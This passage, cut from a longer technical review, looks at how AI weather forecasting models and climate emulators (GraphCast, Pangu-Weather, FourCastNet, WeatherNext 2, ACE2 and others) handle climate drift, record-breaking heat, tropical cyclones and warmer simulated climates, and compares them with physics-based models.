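*Turning Up the Heat* (Ennis, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the missing control. It tested GraphCast and Pangu on 60 heat waves in the United States between 2000 and 2023. In each season, eight fell in the training years (up to 2017) and seven in later years. A heat wave meant at least three days in the hottest 5% for the season over a large area. The researchers started each forecast so that the heat wave began on day 10, and compared the result with ERA5.

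Both models' heat wave errors don't look like ageing. In spring and summer, both models were too cold throughout the forecast, whether or not the heat wave came from the training years. In all four seasons, both had smaller errors in the later years. Pangu had a warm bias before winter heat waves, which was larger in the training years.

The choice of dates would also be expected to produce a cold bias. Ennis and colleagues picked dates that turned out unusually hot, and even an unbiased 10-day forecast will on average be too cold for such dates. This affects both periods, so comparing them is still informative, but we can't infer much about ordinary days from the size of the bias. The sample is also small, and Ennis and colleagues caution that broad conclusions would need more events. With seven or eight heat waves per group, a few unusually difficult ones could hide a change of a few tenths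 of a degree.

### Wind in northern Norway

*A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026) tested directly for a loss of accuracy after training and found no statistically significant one. It evaluated GraphCast and FourCastNet 3. FourCastNet 3 is a later design than the version Landsberg and Barnes used, but its training data are hardly newer, ending in 2016. Chen and colleagues compared wind speed forecasts for 6 to 72 hours ahead with measurements from 12 weather stations among the fjords and islands. Both AI models started all their forecasts from ERA5, so their inputs matched the kind of data they were trained on.

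Over 2016–2022, the RMSE was 2.96 m/s for FourCastNet 3, 2.94 m/s for GraphCast and 2.89 m/s for HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. To compare training years with later ones, the researchers extended the AI forecasts back to 2010. They estimated uncertainty by resampling the record in seven-day blocks, which keeps the days of one storm together. FourCastNet 3's RMSE was 0.010 m/s higher in the years after training than in the training years (95% interval −0.077 to 0.096), and GraphCast's was 0.049 m/s lower (−0.144 to 0.047).

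These intervals rule out an RMSE increase of more than about 3% for FourCastNet 3 and 2% for GraphCast, but they are less informative about bias. FourCastNet 3 underestimated the wind by 0.85 m/s on average, and that bias could have grown by roughly another 0.3 m/s without pushing its RMSE outside the interval.

Comparing the models with HRES is more sensitive, because a stormy year raises every model's errors. FourCastNet 3's RMSE was on average 0.03 m/s higher than HRES's in 2016 and 2017, and 0.09 m/s higher from 2018 to 2022. GraphCast's gap grew from 0.02 to 0.05 m/s over the same periods. Chen and colleagues see no consistent upward trend in these figures, and there is none after 2018. But if the years are independent, their yearly intervals imply that the gap increased between the two periods by about 0.06 ± 0.04 m/s for FourCastNet 3, which is unlikely to be due to chance. GraphCast's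 increase of 0.03 ± 0.03 m/s is borderline.

Ageing is still not the most likely cause. ECMWF regularly upgrades HRES while the two networks stay fixed, so HRES may have improved. FourCastNet 3's gap also hardly changed in 2017, the first year after its training data end, and widened in 2018, when GraphCast's did too.

The larger limitation is that the study measures wind speed, which has no trend as steady as temperature's for a model to lag behind. It is good evidence that these models didn't get much worse at forecasting wind in this region, but it hardly tests for a temperature bias. It does show why a comparison with a physics-based model is useful. HRES, which wasn't trained on past weather as GraphCast was, underestimated the wind by 1.21 m/s, close to GraphCast's 1.26 m/s. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the underestimates to terrain too fine for the models' grids.

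### Forty-four years of GraphCast forecasts

A hindcast is a forecast made after the event from the data for an earlier date. In *UT-GraphCast Hindcast Dataset (1979–2024)*, Sudharsan, Singh and colleagues (2025) used GraphCast to produce a 15-day global hindcast for every day in those years, using ERA5 both to start the hindcasts and to check them. They report no significant trend from 1980 to 2023 in the average two-day-ahead error for the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals. Forecasters use this height, about 5.5 km up, to follow large-scale highs and lows.

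This is a long global record, but most of it cannot show whether GraphCast is ageing, because the model trained on those same years. Sudharsan and colleagues give the training period as 1979–2019, while *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) gives 1979–2017 for the original training and mentions further tuning on ECMWF's operational data. At most six of the 44 years came after the original training period. Sudharsan and colleagues do not report the trend's slope or an interval around it, so readers cannot tell how large a deterioration would have gone undetected.

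Even a perfectly stable model's error should have fallen over time, because growing satellite coverage should have made the starting data more accurate and the forecasts easier. A flat error could therefore hide some loss of skill in the most recent years. Sudharsan and colleagues mention a mild warm bias over the continents in summer, the opposite of what a model tuned to a colder climate should have. They give no yearly figures for that bias either.

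### How a real bias and a flat error can both hold

These results are compatible with the winter cold bias because they concern other variables, and because an overall error is a poor measure of a regional bias. If a model were 0.35 K too cold on land in one season and unbiased otherwise, its global annual mean error would be about −0.02 K. Even in the affected season, the RMSE would barely change, as in the earlier example with a bias of the same size.

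A constant bias, however large, produces no trend in a model's error. A model could be 2 K too cold in every winter since 1980 and still show no trend. A flat trend is therefore evidence against ageing but not against bias. Nor is a cold bias in 2020–2025 evidence of ageing on its own, because the model may have been just as cold in earlier years.

### A comparison that would separate ageing from constant bias

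The two explanations lead to different predictions for earlier years. Suppose the climate warms steadily at 0.27 K a decade, and FourCastNet makes 2-day forecasts, all starting from ERA5, for winters before, near and after the middle of its training period.

| Winter | Warming relative to 1997 | Constant bias predicts | Pull towards the training mean predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | −0.35 K | −0.35 K | +0.18 K |
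| 1997 | 0 | −0.35 K | 0 |
| 2023 | +0.70 K | −0.35 K | −0.35 K |

Landsberg and Barnes tested the weather models only around 2023, when the two predictions agree. For 1984, the predictions differ by half a degree and have opposite signs. One hint comes from earlier work they cite, which found that AI weather models were generally too warm in the colder climate of 1955, though results varied by model. If the bias disappeared in every year once the forecasts started from ERA5, the cause would be the GFS data instead.

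A network may overfit its training years, so its bias could be small through 2015, when training ends, and jump in 2016 without any change in the climate. A bias that grows steadily with temperature both before and after that date would instead point to ageing. Comparing the network with a physics-based model run from the same starting data would help account for differences in how predictable each winter was.

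A cleaner experiment would train the same network twice on periods of equal length, for example 1979–1998 and 1996–2015, and test both copies on the winters of 2020–2025. Both copies would have the same design, starting data and test weather, so a colder bias in the first would have to come from its older training data. Sudharsan and colleagues mention, without giving figures, that versions of GraphCast trained through 2020 forecast recent years better than versions trained only through 2017. But the newer versions also had more training data.

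*Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) compares the emulator's regional trends with observed ones, and argues that a small average bias does not guarantee realistic trends. Trends can also help test whether an emulator is pulled towards its training mean. If it is, it should warm too slowly, with temperatures too high in the early decades and too low in the later ones. Landsberg and Barnes already have ACE2 simulations from 1940 to 2020, so they could check for this without running the model again. If the winters of the 1940s and 1950s were also about 0.35 K too cold, the pull would be an unlikely explanation for ACE2's cold bias.

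## Do AI weather models miss record-breaking extremes?

A record-breaking event is a value above the local maximum or below the local minimum for a fixed past period. Two studies disagree about how well AI weather models forecast such events. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that three leading AI models did worse than ECMWF's physics-based model. Six months later, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that two newer AI models did better. Much of the disagreement, though probably not all of it, comes from how the two teams compared the models.

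### Records in 2018 and 2020

Zhang and colleagues found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month and each land grid cell outside Antarctica. They counted any later value beyond these limits as a record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one cell at one time (midnight or noon UTC), so a single heat wave can add thousands.

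By 2020, slow drift had already changed how often temperature records were broken. Readings every six hours over 39 years give about 4,700 values for each month and place. In an unchanging climate, about one in 4,700 new readings would set a heat record, and the same share would set a cold record. In 2020, about one in 1,100 readings set a heat record and one in 5,400 set a cold record. One year's weather can distort such figures, but warming should produce more heat records and fewer cold ones.

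The AI models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Like the physics-based model HRES, each gives a single forecast rather than an ensemble. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models forecast wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and shrank after day five. The available forecasts for 2018 showed the same pattern.

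The AI models generally forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the old record, while HRES's errors grew much less. Zhang and colleagues infer that the networks' forecasts have a soft limit near the most extreme local value in their training data. They argue that the networks interpolate between past weather patterns, while HRES solves physical equations that still hold in unprecedented conditions.

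### Records in 2022

Wessel and colleagues tested two Google ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. They compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, both raw and after a standard statistical correction based on its errors in 2018 and 2019. Like Zhang and colleagues, they set the record thresholds from ERA5 for 1979–2017, but they did so separately for each hour, so that an unusually warm night could also be a record. They checked the forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis.

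| Ensemble | Records above every member | Brier score, 3 days ahead | Forecast records per observed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | reference | 0.68 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% lower | 1.39 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% lower | about 1.05 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% lower | 1.03 |

The ranges in the first column of results cover lead times from 12 hours to five days. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not, so lower is better. The last column tests calibration. It gives the number of records implied by the forecast probabilities divided by the number that occurred, which should equal 1.

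In about two of every five record cases, none of the 50 physics-based forecasts was hot enough. Even a perfect ensemble would miss some records picked in hindsight, but the physics-based ensemble's forecasts were also too close together. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature at noon UTC was higher than all of its members had predicted only 12 and 36 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial chance to temperatures near the observed one.

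The corrected ensemble missed as few records as the AI models did. Most of the gap in missed records therefore came from an error that simple statistics can fix, not because physical equations cannot produce record heat. However, the corrected ensemble forecast 39% too many records, and the AI models still had clearly better Brier scores. ECMWF has given its ensemble a finer grid since 2022, so the current version may do better.

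Scoring the forecasts against weather station data gave a similar ranking with smaller differences. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% lower than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% lower at 84 hours. The AI ensembles missed 50–52% of station records completely, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one. Many of these misses probably occurred because a station measures conditions at a single point, while a forecast gives an average over a grid cell.

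### Calibration against a different reference

ERA5 and the operational analysis often disagree about which events are records. Wessel and colleagues counted 795,818 record cases for 2022 in the operational analysis and 622,799 in ERA5, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

The choice matters greatly for calibration. *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records* (Wang, Zhang and Hou, 2026) checked 2022 forecasts for one to seven days ahead against ERA5. By this test, the AI model WeatherNext 2 badly underestimated the frequency of records, forecasting only 0.37 for each one observed, while the physics-based ensemble was nearly right at 1.09. This is the opposite of the result in the table.

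Several differences probably contributed. Google had tuned WeatherNext 2 to the operational analysis, which is cooler than ERA5 over much of the tropics and South and East Asia. Wang and colleagues also used a coarser grid and daily maximum temperatures, which leave out most night-time records. Wessel and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble was much better calibrated by day than at night.

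WeatherNext 2 still had a Brier score 11% lower than the physics-based ensemble's in this test. The score also penalises probability given to records that do not happen, so a model can gain more from avoiding false alarms than it loses by forecasting too few records. When Wang and colleagues corrected WeatherNext 2 with a bell-curve method, its score for the whole range of temperatures improved by 29%, but it forecast almost twice as many records as occurred.

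### Why a mean forecast never signals some records

Wessel and colleagues argue that Zhang and colleagues compared two different kinds of forecast. A model trained to minimise squared error scores best by forecasting the mean of all the outcomes that are still possible, whereas HRES simulates one possible course of the weather.

Suppose that the current weather leaves an 80% chance of 36 °C in a few days' time and a 20% chance of 42 °C, and that the local record is 40 °C. The mean is

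0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 42 = 37.2 °C

A model that forecasts the mean will give 37.2 °C whenever this situation arises, even if it has learned the odds perfectly. It will never forecast a record, although one follows a fifth of the time. Pangu-Weather's developers trained it on absolute error, according to Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. Absolute error is smallest at the median, so Pangu-Weather would give an even cooler forecast of 36 °C.

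A single physics-based run that follows the same odds would show 42 °C 20% of the time, and a large ensemble would give a 20% chance of a record in every forecast. Their scores are as follows.

| Forecast | Signals a record | RMSE on days that reach 42 °C | Brier score for a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | never | 4.8 °C | 0.20 |
| Single run | 20% of the time | 5.4 °C | 0.32 |
| Large ensemble | 20% chance every time | 4.8 °C (its mean) | 0.16 |

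The single run forecasts the right number of records but usually puts them on the wrong days, so its Brier score is the worst of the three. Because the number of forecast records is a poor guide to which model is more useful, Wessel and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities.

### What averaging leaves unexplained

The mean-forecast argument explains why the AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested forecast too few records, but not why HRES had smaller errors on the records that occurred. On days that reach 42 °C, the single run in the example still forecasts 36 °C four times out of five. Its average forecast on those days is 37.2 °C, the same as the mean forecast, and its RMSE is larger. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as better information about the coming weather or a warm bias.

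Wessel and colleagues report that for records in 2022, HRES was warmer than the mean of the physics-based ensemble more than 80% of the time. They attribute this to averaging, which pulls the ensemble mean towards the middle. But if HRES were just another draw from the same distribution as the ensemble members, it would be above their mean only about half the time, whatever weather followed. HRES's finer grid could explain the difference, as could its starting conditions, which lack the small disturbances that ECMWF adds to the ensemble members.

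Zhang and colleagues' main test scores only the days on which a record occurred, so it would favor a model that tends to forecast temperatures that are too high. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. In the example, adding 3 °C to every mean forecast would cut the error on 42 °C days from 4.8 to 1.8 °C but raise the RMSE over all days from 2.4 to 3.8 °C. HRES did forecast slightly too many heat records at short lead times, where it also outperformed the AI models by the most.

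To test whether exaggerated forecasts explained HRES's lead, Zhang and colleagues selected the cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. A model that exaggerated would do badly on such a sample, yet HRES again had smaller errors than GraphCast. This sample was much smaller and left out every record that GraphCast failed to forecast, but the result makes it unlikely that exaggeration explains all of HRES's lead.

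In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 but scored HRES against its own operational analysis, which was slightly less extreme than ERA5 on ERA5's record dates. This difference should have favored HRES slightly. HRES was still ahead when they repeated the comparison with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, choosing the records from the operational analysis and scoring every model against it.

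The nearly linear growth of the AI errors is weaker evidence for a ceiling than it first appears. Suppose that temperatures at a location follow a bell curve around a normal value μ, and that a mean forecast accounts for a share r² of their variance. On days when the temperature turns out to be y, the forecasts average

μ + r²(y − μ)

so they are too cool by (1 − r²)(y − μ), which grows linearly without any ceiling. If r² is 0.9, a day 10 °C above normal comes out 1 °C too cool and a day 15 °C above normal comes out 1.5 °C too cool. A hard ceiling at the old record would instead add a full degree of error for each further degree. The slope of the line is therefore more informative than its straightness.

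Averaging explains the timing less well. The AI models were furthest behind at short lead times, when the range of possible outcomes is narrowest and so averaging should do the least harm. A general cold bias, like the one Landsberg and Barnes found in hot forecasts, could also have contributed.

### The same forecasts, with the opposite ranking

Zhang and colleagues also allowed for smooth forecasts by raising or lowering all of a model's forecasts by some multiple of their standard deviation. They then measured recall (the share of actual records that the model forecast) and precision (the share of forecast records that occurred). A model whose forecasts fall just short of a record can do well on this test once they are adjusted. HRES still had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall for heat, cold and wind.

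*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* reports nearly the opposite ranking for 2020. It compared the same three AI models with HRES, but first turned each forecast into probabilities. For every grid point and lead time, a statistical method estimated these from the temperatures that had followed forecasts of a given value. If 40 °C would be a record and a fifth of 37.2 °C forecasts preceded a day that hot, the method would assign a 20% chance of a record. The probabilities based on GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed at record thresholds.

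This suggests that the AI forecasts contained useful information about records even when the forecast temperatures were too low. But the study fitted and scored the probabilities on the same 702 forecasts, which could overstate their accuracy at a grid point with only a handful of records. It also used grid cells six times as wide as those of Zhang and colleagues, so HRES's local detail counted for less.

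Wang and colleagues found supporting evidence using separate years for fitting and scoring. They trained a neural network on Pangu-Weather forecasts from 2018 to 2020 to produce ensembles, then tested it on 2022. Pangu-Weather alone forecast 0.67 records for each one observed. With the added network, it forecast 1.07 and had a lower Brier score for records than WeatherNext 2 had with or without the bell-curve correction. The added network also received information about the land surface and local climate, so the improvement did not all come from information already in Pangu-Weather's forecasts. Still, Pangu-Weather, trained only on data up to 2017, was a good enough basis for well-calibrated record forecasts in 2022.

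### Had the models already seen hotter years?

Both studies define records relative to the years 1979–2017. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained on those same years, but the GraphCast version that produced the 2020 forecasts was trained through 2019, so its training data may already have included heat as extreme as some of the 2020 records.

Google produced each year of WeatherGen forecasts with a version fine-tuned on operational analyses from 2016 up to the start of that year (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*). The version used for 2022 was therefore trained on four years of data from after the baseline.

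The training years behind WeatherNext 2's 2022 forecasts are less clear. Alet and colleagues used 2022 to choose between designs, then trained the final version on data through 2022. Google's page on the forecast archive lists the training datasets but not the years used. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which describes the model's successor, tested WeatherNext 2 on 2024 with a version trained through 2023. If Google did the same for 2022, the model had trained only on earlier years, although 2022 had still influenced the choice of design. If the archive came from the final version, the model had trained on the test year, and its 2022 scores overstate its skill. WeatherGen did nearly as well, however, so the main result does not depend on which version Google used.

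Four extra years of training data make the test easier, but probably not by enough to explain the result. In an unchanging climate, 39 out of every 43 values above the 1979–2017 maximum, or 91%, would also be above the 1979–2021 maximum. Warming lowers that share, because the extra years were hotter than most of the baseline. Some of the 2022 records must therefore have been within the range of the AI models' training data, but most were probably still new for their location. Wessel and colleagues claim only that problems with extrapolation did not make the AI forecasts worse than those of the physics-based ensemble, not that there were no such problems.

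GraphCast's developers fine-tuned its operational version on data from 2016–2021, which includes the 2020 test year, but Zhang and colleagues found that it underestimated record-breaking heat just as the other AI models did. A shortage of such heat in the training data is a less convincing explanation for this model, because it had trained on the test events. Averaging or a coarser grid could produce underestimates whether or not a model had trained on those events.

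### Unprecedented locally or everywhere

Every record in these studies is local. A 40 °C afternoon would have broken the old record in most of England, but it is ordinary in Baghdad, and a global model trains on data from both places. Such an afternoon in England can count as familiar if the model can apply what it learned in one region to another. An event with no close counterpart anywhere in the training data is a harder test.

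Researchers can test how a model handles unfamiliar events by removing similar events from its training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, describes two examples. In 2019, Scher and Messori trained a neural network on the Lorenz-63 system, three simple equations with chaotic solutions. The network reproduced the system almost perfectly when trained on its full range of behaviour, but did very poorly on any part that the researchers had removed. In 2025, Sun and colleagues trained FourCastNet without strong tropical cyclones, and it then forecast Category 5 storms, the most intense class, poorly.

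The cyclone experiment tests extrapolation more directly than a comparison of record days does, because the researchers controlled which storms the model had seen. In that experiment, FourCastNet could not reliably forecast the strongest storms after training only on weaker ones. The result is less informative about heat, where a new record often exceeds the old one by only a degree or two.

GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's AI weather model, did forecast the 2024 Dubai rainfall up to eight days ahead, although it was roughly twice the highest value for the region in the training data. In a 2026 study cited by Messori and colleagues, Sun and colleagues attribute this success to training on storms in other regions that had developed in a similar way, and they call this transfer "translocation". A more direct test of this explanation would be to remove those storms from the training data, retrain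 the model and check whether it still forecasts the rain.

If transfer of this kind also helps with heat, models should do worst in the hottest places, which have no hotter region to learn from. Zhang and colleagues found similar underestimates in the tropics, subtropics, midlatitudes and far north, so their results show no obvious sign of such transfer. But neither they nor Wessel and colleagues tested separately the records that closely resemble events elsewhere and those that don't. Temperature alone may not be enough to judge that resemblance, since a heat wave can combine a familiar temperature with an unfamiliar pattern of winds and dry soil.

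An event can also be familiar in one respect and new in another. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains, and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Messori and colleagues report that, three to four days ahead, AI models forecast the front's timing and position better than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the AI models did not reproduce its extreme temperature contrast. The researchers suspect that the networks had learned how fast such fronts usually travel, which would help with timing but not with a record contrast.

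The 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave is a closer parallel to the disputed records. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as accurate as HRES at individual locations but had larger errors over the whole region and period. At short lead times HRES did better than the AI models, which it had not done in ordinary summers. This suggests that the AI models had particular difficulty with the extreme heat, although HRES was worse at forecasting the sharp cooling that followed.

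Messori and colleagues conclude that physics-based models generally still outperform AI models on record-breaking events. But only a few of the 73 studies they reviewed covered such events, and almost all of those tested models that give a single forecast. The review included only peer-reviewed work, which excluded newer results such as those of Wessel and colleagues.

### AI ensembles and tropical cyclones

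Strong tropical cyclones are rare in the training data, but most are not unprecedented. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones whose winds peaked at 64 knots (119 km/h) or more. For 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, they used FourCastNet 3 and GenCast (the original version of WeatherGen), both trained on ERA5. For 53 storms in 2025, they used WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2.

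The AI models were better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at forecasting where the storms would go. Chalumeau and colleagues scored each ensemble by how much probability it placed near the storm's actual position. They compared only storms that every model had tracked well enough, which left 106 from the earlier period and 41 from 2025. GenCast beat the ECMWF ensemble on 68% of the earlier storms, and FourCastNet 3 beat it on 58%. Among the 2025 storms, WeatherGen beat it on 78% and WeatherNext 2 on about 90%.

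WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 underestimated the storms' peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the operational analysis on average. The AI ensembles also had too little spread, so the actual winds fell outside their range too often.

These weak winds may come from the training data rather than from a failure to extrapolate. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of tropical cyclones, and the storms in both AI models were about as strong as those in ERA5, even though Google had fine-tuned the models on the operational analysis. The models also reproduced the link between strong winds and low central pressure almost as closely as the analysis does. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that the resemblance to ERA5 does not prove that early training on ERA5 caused the bias. If it did, training on more ERA5 storms would not correct it, because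 their winds are too weak.

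## What happens when the climate moves far beyond the training record?

Slow drift takes decades to build up, but researchers can test its effects now in a simulated climate. At the present rate of 0.27 K a decade, another 1.5 K of global warming would take about 55 years. A physics-based model can already simulate the weather of that warmer world, where any error that grows in proportion to warming will be more than five times as large as after ten years of real use. However, the correct answers in such a test also come from a model, and some faults may appear only in climates in which no current forecast model will ever be used.

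### Weather forecasts started in 1955 and 2049

Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, tested AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather by starting a 10-day forecast on every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. They took the starting weather from ERA5 for 1955, from ECMWF's operational analysis for 2023 and from a detailed physics-based simulation for 2049, and checked each forecast against the same source. Compared with 2023, 1955 was about 1.4 K colder and the simulated 2049 was about 1.5 K warmer, or 2.9 K above the pre-industrial level. None of the three networks had trained on data from before 1979 or after 2021.

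The forecasts remained skilful in all three climates. The RMSE for temperature two metres above the ground was similar in 2049 and 2023. Rackow and colleagues infer that the dynamics that govern weather over a few days may not change fundamentally as the climate warms. If so, these models mostly face covariate shift, not concept shift. However, ECMWF's physics-based model underlies the 2049 simulation, and AIFS and GraphCast were both trained partly on its data. That may have made the simulated weather easier for them to predict.

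The global mean temperature was less stable. Over ten days, the forecasts drifted away from the reference by the following amounts.

| Model | 1955 | 2023 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | +0.3 K | about 0 | −0.4 K |
| GraphCast | +0.3 K | about 0 | about 0 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.3 K | −0.3 K | −0.7 K |

AIFS warmed in the cold year and cooled in the warm one, as expected if it is pulled towards its training data. A constant bias would have had the same sign in both years. Pangu-Weather cooled by 0.3 K even in 1955, so much of its cold bias is unrelated to warming. The same may be true of the winter bias that Landsberg and Barnes found in it. In 2049 it cooled by a further 0.4 K, the same amount as AIFS. GraphCast averaged zero for 2049 because its cooling over land offset its warming over the tropical oceans.

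The forecasts' cold bias over land in 2049 was generally strongest where the simulation was warmest compared with 2023, which supports a link with climate change. To rule out differences between the datasets as the cause, Rackow and colleagues also ran forecasts for 2020, 2025 and 2049 using only the simulation. The strong cold bias again appeared only in 2049.

Missing inputs explain part of the drift. In the simulation, the Weddell Sea off Antarctica had lost much of its ice by 2049. The networks have no sea-ice input, so their forecasts drifted back to the air temperatures that occurred when ice covered the sea. This is concept shift caused by a hidden variable, as in the fire-risk model that lacks soil moisture.

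For a model in use today, these results imply only a small drift. AIFS had almost no global bias in 2023 and a cold bias of 0.4 K in a climate 1.5 K warmer. If the bias grows linearly with warming, ten years of warming at the present rate would add about 0.07 K to the model's error on day ten, though probably more over land. The error stays small partly because each forecast starts from a new analysis of the current weather and has only ten days to drift.

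A follow-up paper, *Architectural Sensitivity of AI Weather Prediction Models* (Amiramjadi, Roth and Nowack, 2026), tested AIFS, GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM in the same three climates and found errors both towards and away from the training climate. NeuralGCM is a Google hybrid that uses physical equations for large-scale air motion and a neural network for smaller-scale processes. In 2049, GraphCast again cooled over northern land, most strongly from June to August, while GenCast developed a warm bias over the southern oceans, away from its training climate. Skill declined most near the poles, and GenCast had almost no skill by day ten in 2049. AIFS and NeuralGCM were the most stable.

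### Climate emulators above a warmer ocean

Climate emulators have far longer to drift because they receive no new observations of the atmosphere during a run. In the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP), six groups used eight emulators to simulate the atmosphere from October 1978 to the end of 2024. The only inputs that changed over time were observed sea surface temperatures, sea ice and the seasonal cycle of sunlight. Each group ran its models five times. The organisers also asked for runs with the whole ocean surface warmed by 2 K and by 4 K.

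Nobody has observed the atmosphere above such an ocean, but physics-based models plausibly predict that air over the sea warms about as much as the water and air over land warms more. *AIMIP Phase 1* compares the emulators with one such model, CM4, and with ERA5 for the ten years after training.

| Emulator | Land when the ocean is warmer | Warming in 2015–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | warms more than the sea | mostly captured |
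| DLESyM | warms more than the sea | mostly captured |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | warms without the extra land warming | mostly captured |
| ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 | cools | too weak |

Results from the real test decade revealed which three emulators would later cool the land, but not the problems with the two ArchesWeather models. DLESyM's good result also needs some caution. It requires a sea surface temperature at every point on the globe, so its developers fill in the continents from the nearest seas. The extra 2 K or 4 K was added to those filled values too, which may have helped the network warm the land. ArchesWeather, cBottle and MD-1.5 used a constant fill that was left unchanged. Filling cannot explain all the differences between emulators, because ACE2.1 and NeuralGCM don't need it and still responded in opposite ways.

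In *AI and climate modeling update*, a review on the blog RealClimate, Gavin (2026) attributes such failures to networks learning correlations instead of physics. For example, the next state of the atmosphere usually resembles the present one, so a network learns to change little at each step. Its simulated atmosphere may then stay close to its old state after the ocean suddenly warms. That could explain a weak response, but not why the land would cool.

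These runs are relevant only to projections, because it will be a long time before an emulator used for seasonal forecasts has to handle an ocean 2 K warmer.

### Ten real years after training

The 2015–2024 results are more relevant to emulators in use now. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) found that ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 were 0.85 to 1.1 K too cold over land in that decade, relative to a 1981–1999 baseline.

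cBottle is the clearest case of ageing. Its average error over land was −0.04 K in the training years and −0.85 K afterwards. It also seems to have memorised part of the record. High above the equator, the wind reverses direction roughly every 14 months. The correlation between cBottle's winds and this cycle was 0.98 from 1980 to 2014, but −0.1 from 2015 to 2024. The model generates each moment separately from the date and the ocean temperatures, so it cannot carry a cycle forward in time. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it had learned which winds accompanied each pattern of ocean temperatures in the training years.

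ACE2.1 and MD-1.5, by contrast, simulated barely any warming over land even in the training years, so they never learned the trend.

Trends varied widely across the emulators. In ERA5, land warmed by 0.96 K from 1981 to 2014. The middle 90% of emulator runs ranged from −0.28 to 1.18 K, compared with 0.63 to 1.06 K for physics-based models, so the emulators' range was 3.4 times as wide. Across all the temperature and moisture measures that Baxter and colleagues examined, the emulators' range was 2 to 6 times as wide, but for wind trends it was only 0.8 to 1.7 times as wide. Excluding MD-1.5 narrows the emulators' range for land warming to 0.26 to 1.24 K.

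A realistic trend can also have an unrealistic cause. In each ArchesWeather run, land temperatures jumped in a different year between 1981 and 1994. Allowing for the jump lowers the ratio of land to ocean warming by 34% in ArchesWeather and 19% in ArchesWeatherGen.

*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) found less variance in monthly land temperature between AI models (0.73 K²) than between physics-based models (2.18 K²). This does not necessarily contradict the finding of a wide spread, because the comparison left out cBottle and MD-1.5, and monthly temperatures depend mainly on the seasons, which all the emulators had learned from the same ERA5 data. Emulators can agree on the temperature of a typical July and still disagree about how fast Julys are warming.

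The variance hardly changed in the real test decade, 2015–2024, at 0.69 K², so an operator could not have relied on it to detect drift in those years. With a 2 K warmer ocean, it roughly doubled to 1.42 K². Landsberg and colleagues subtracted each model's own average before comparing the models, so the variance would not have revealed a constant cold bias.

### Carbon dioxide as a clock

AIMIP's organisers excluded carbon dioxide from the inputs because a network can use it to identify the year. The annual average concentration rises steadily, so a network can associate each value with the events of a particular year, such as a major El Niño. This is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an input that predicts the answer in the training data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere.

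The original ACE2 takes carbon dioxide as an input. Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* that it reproduced the warming of the lower atmosphere from 1981 to 2014 better than physics-based models did across the tropics and midlatitudes. This is evidence against the idea that its predictions are simply pulled towards the mean of its training data, although it underestimated the trend in each year's hottest temperature in the US Southwest.

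Baxter and colleagues then ran ACE2 with observed ocean temperatures but carbon dioxide fixed at its training average, and the warming over land disappeared. In a similar experiment with physics-based models, which held greenhouse gases and other outside influences at pre-industrial levels, land still warmed by 0.60 K over the 34 years, compared with 0.90 K when those influences changed as they did in reality.

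The historical trend alone cannot show a network how to divide the warming between the two causes. Let S be the ocean warming and C the rise in carbon dioxide, each scaled to go from 0 to 1 over the period, and suppose that land warms by

T = a·S + b·C

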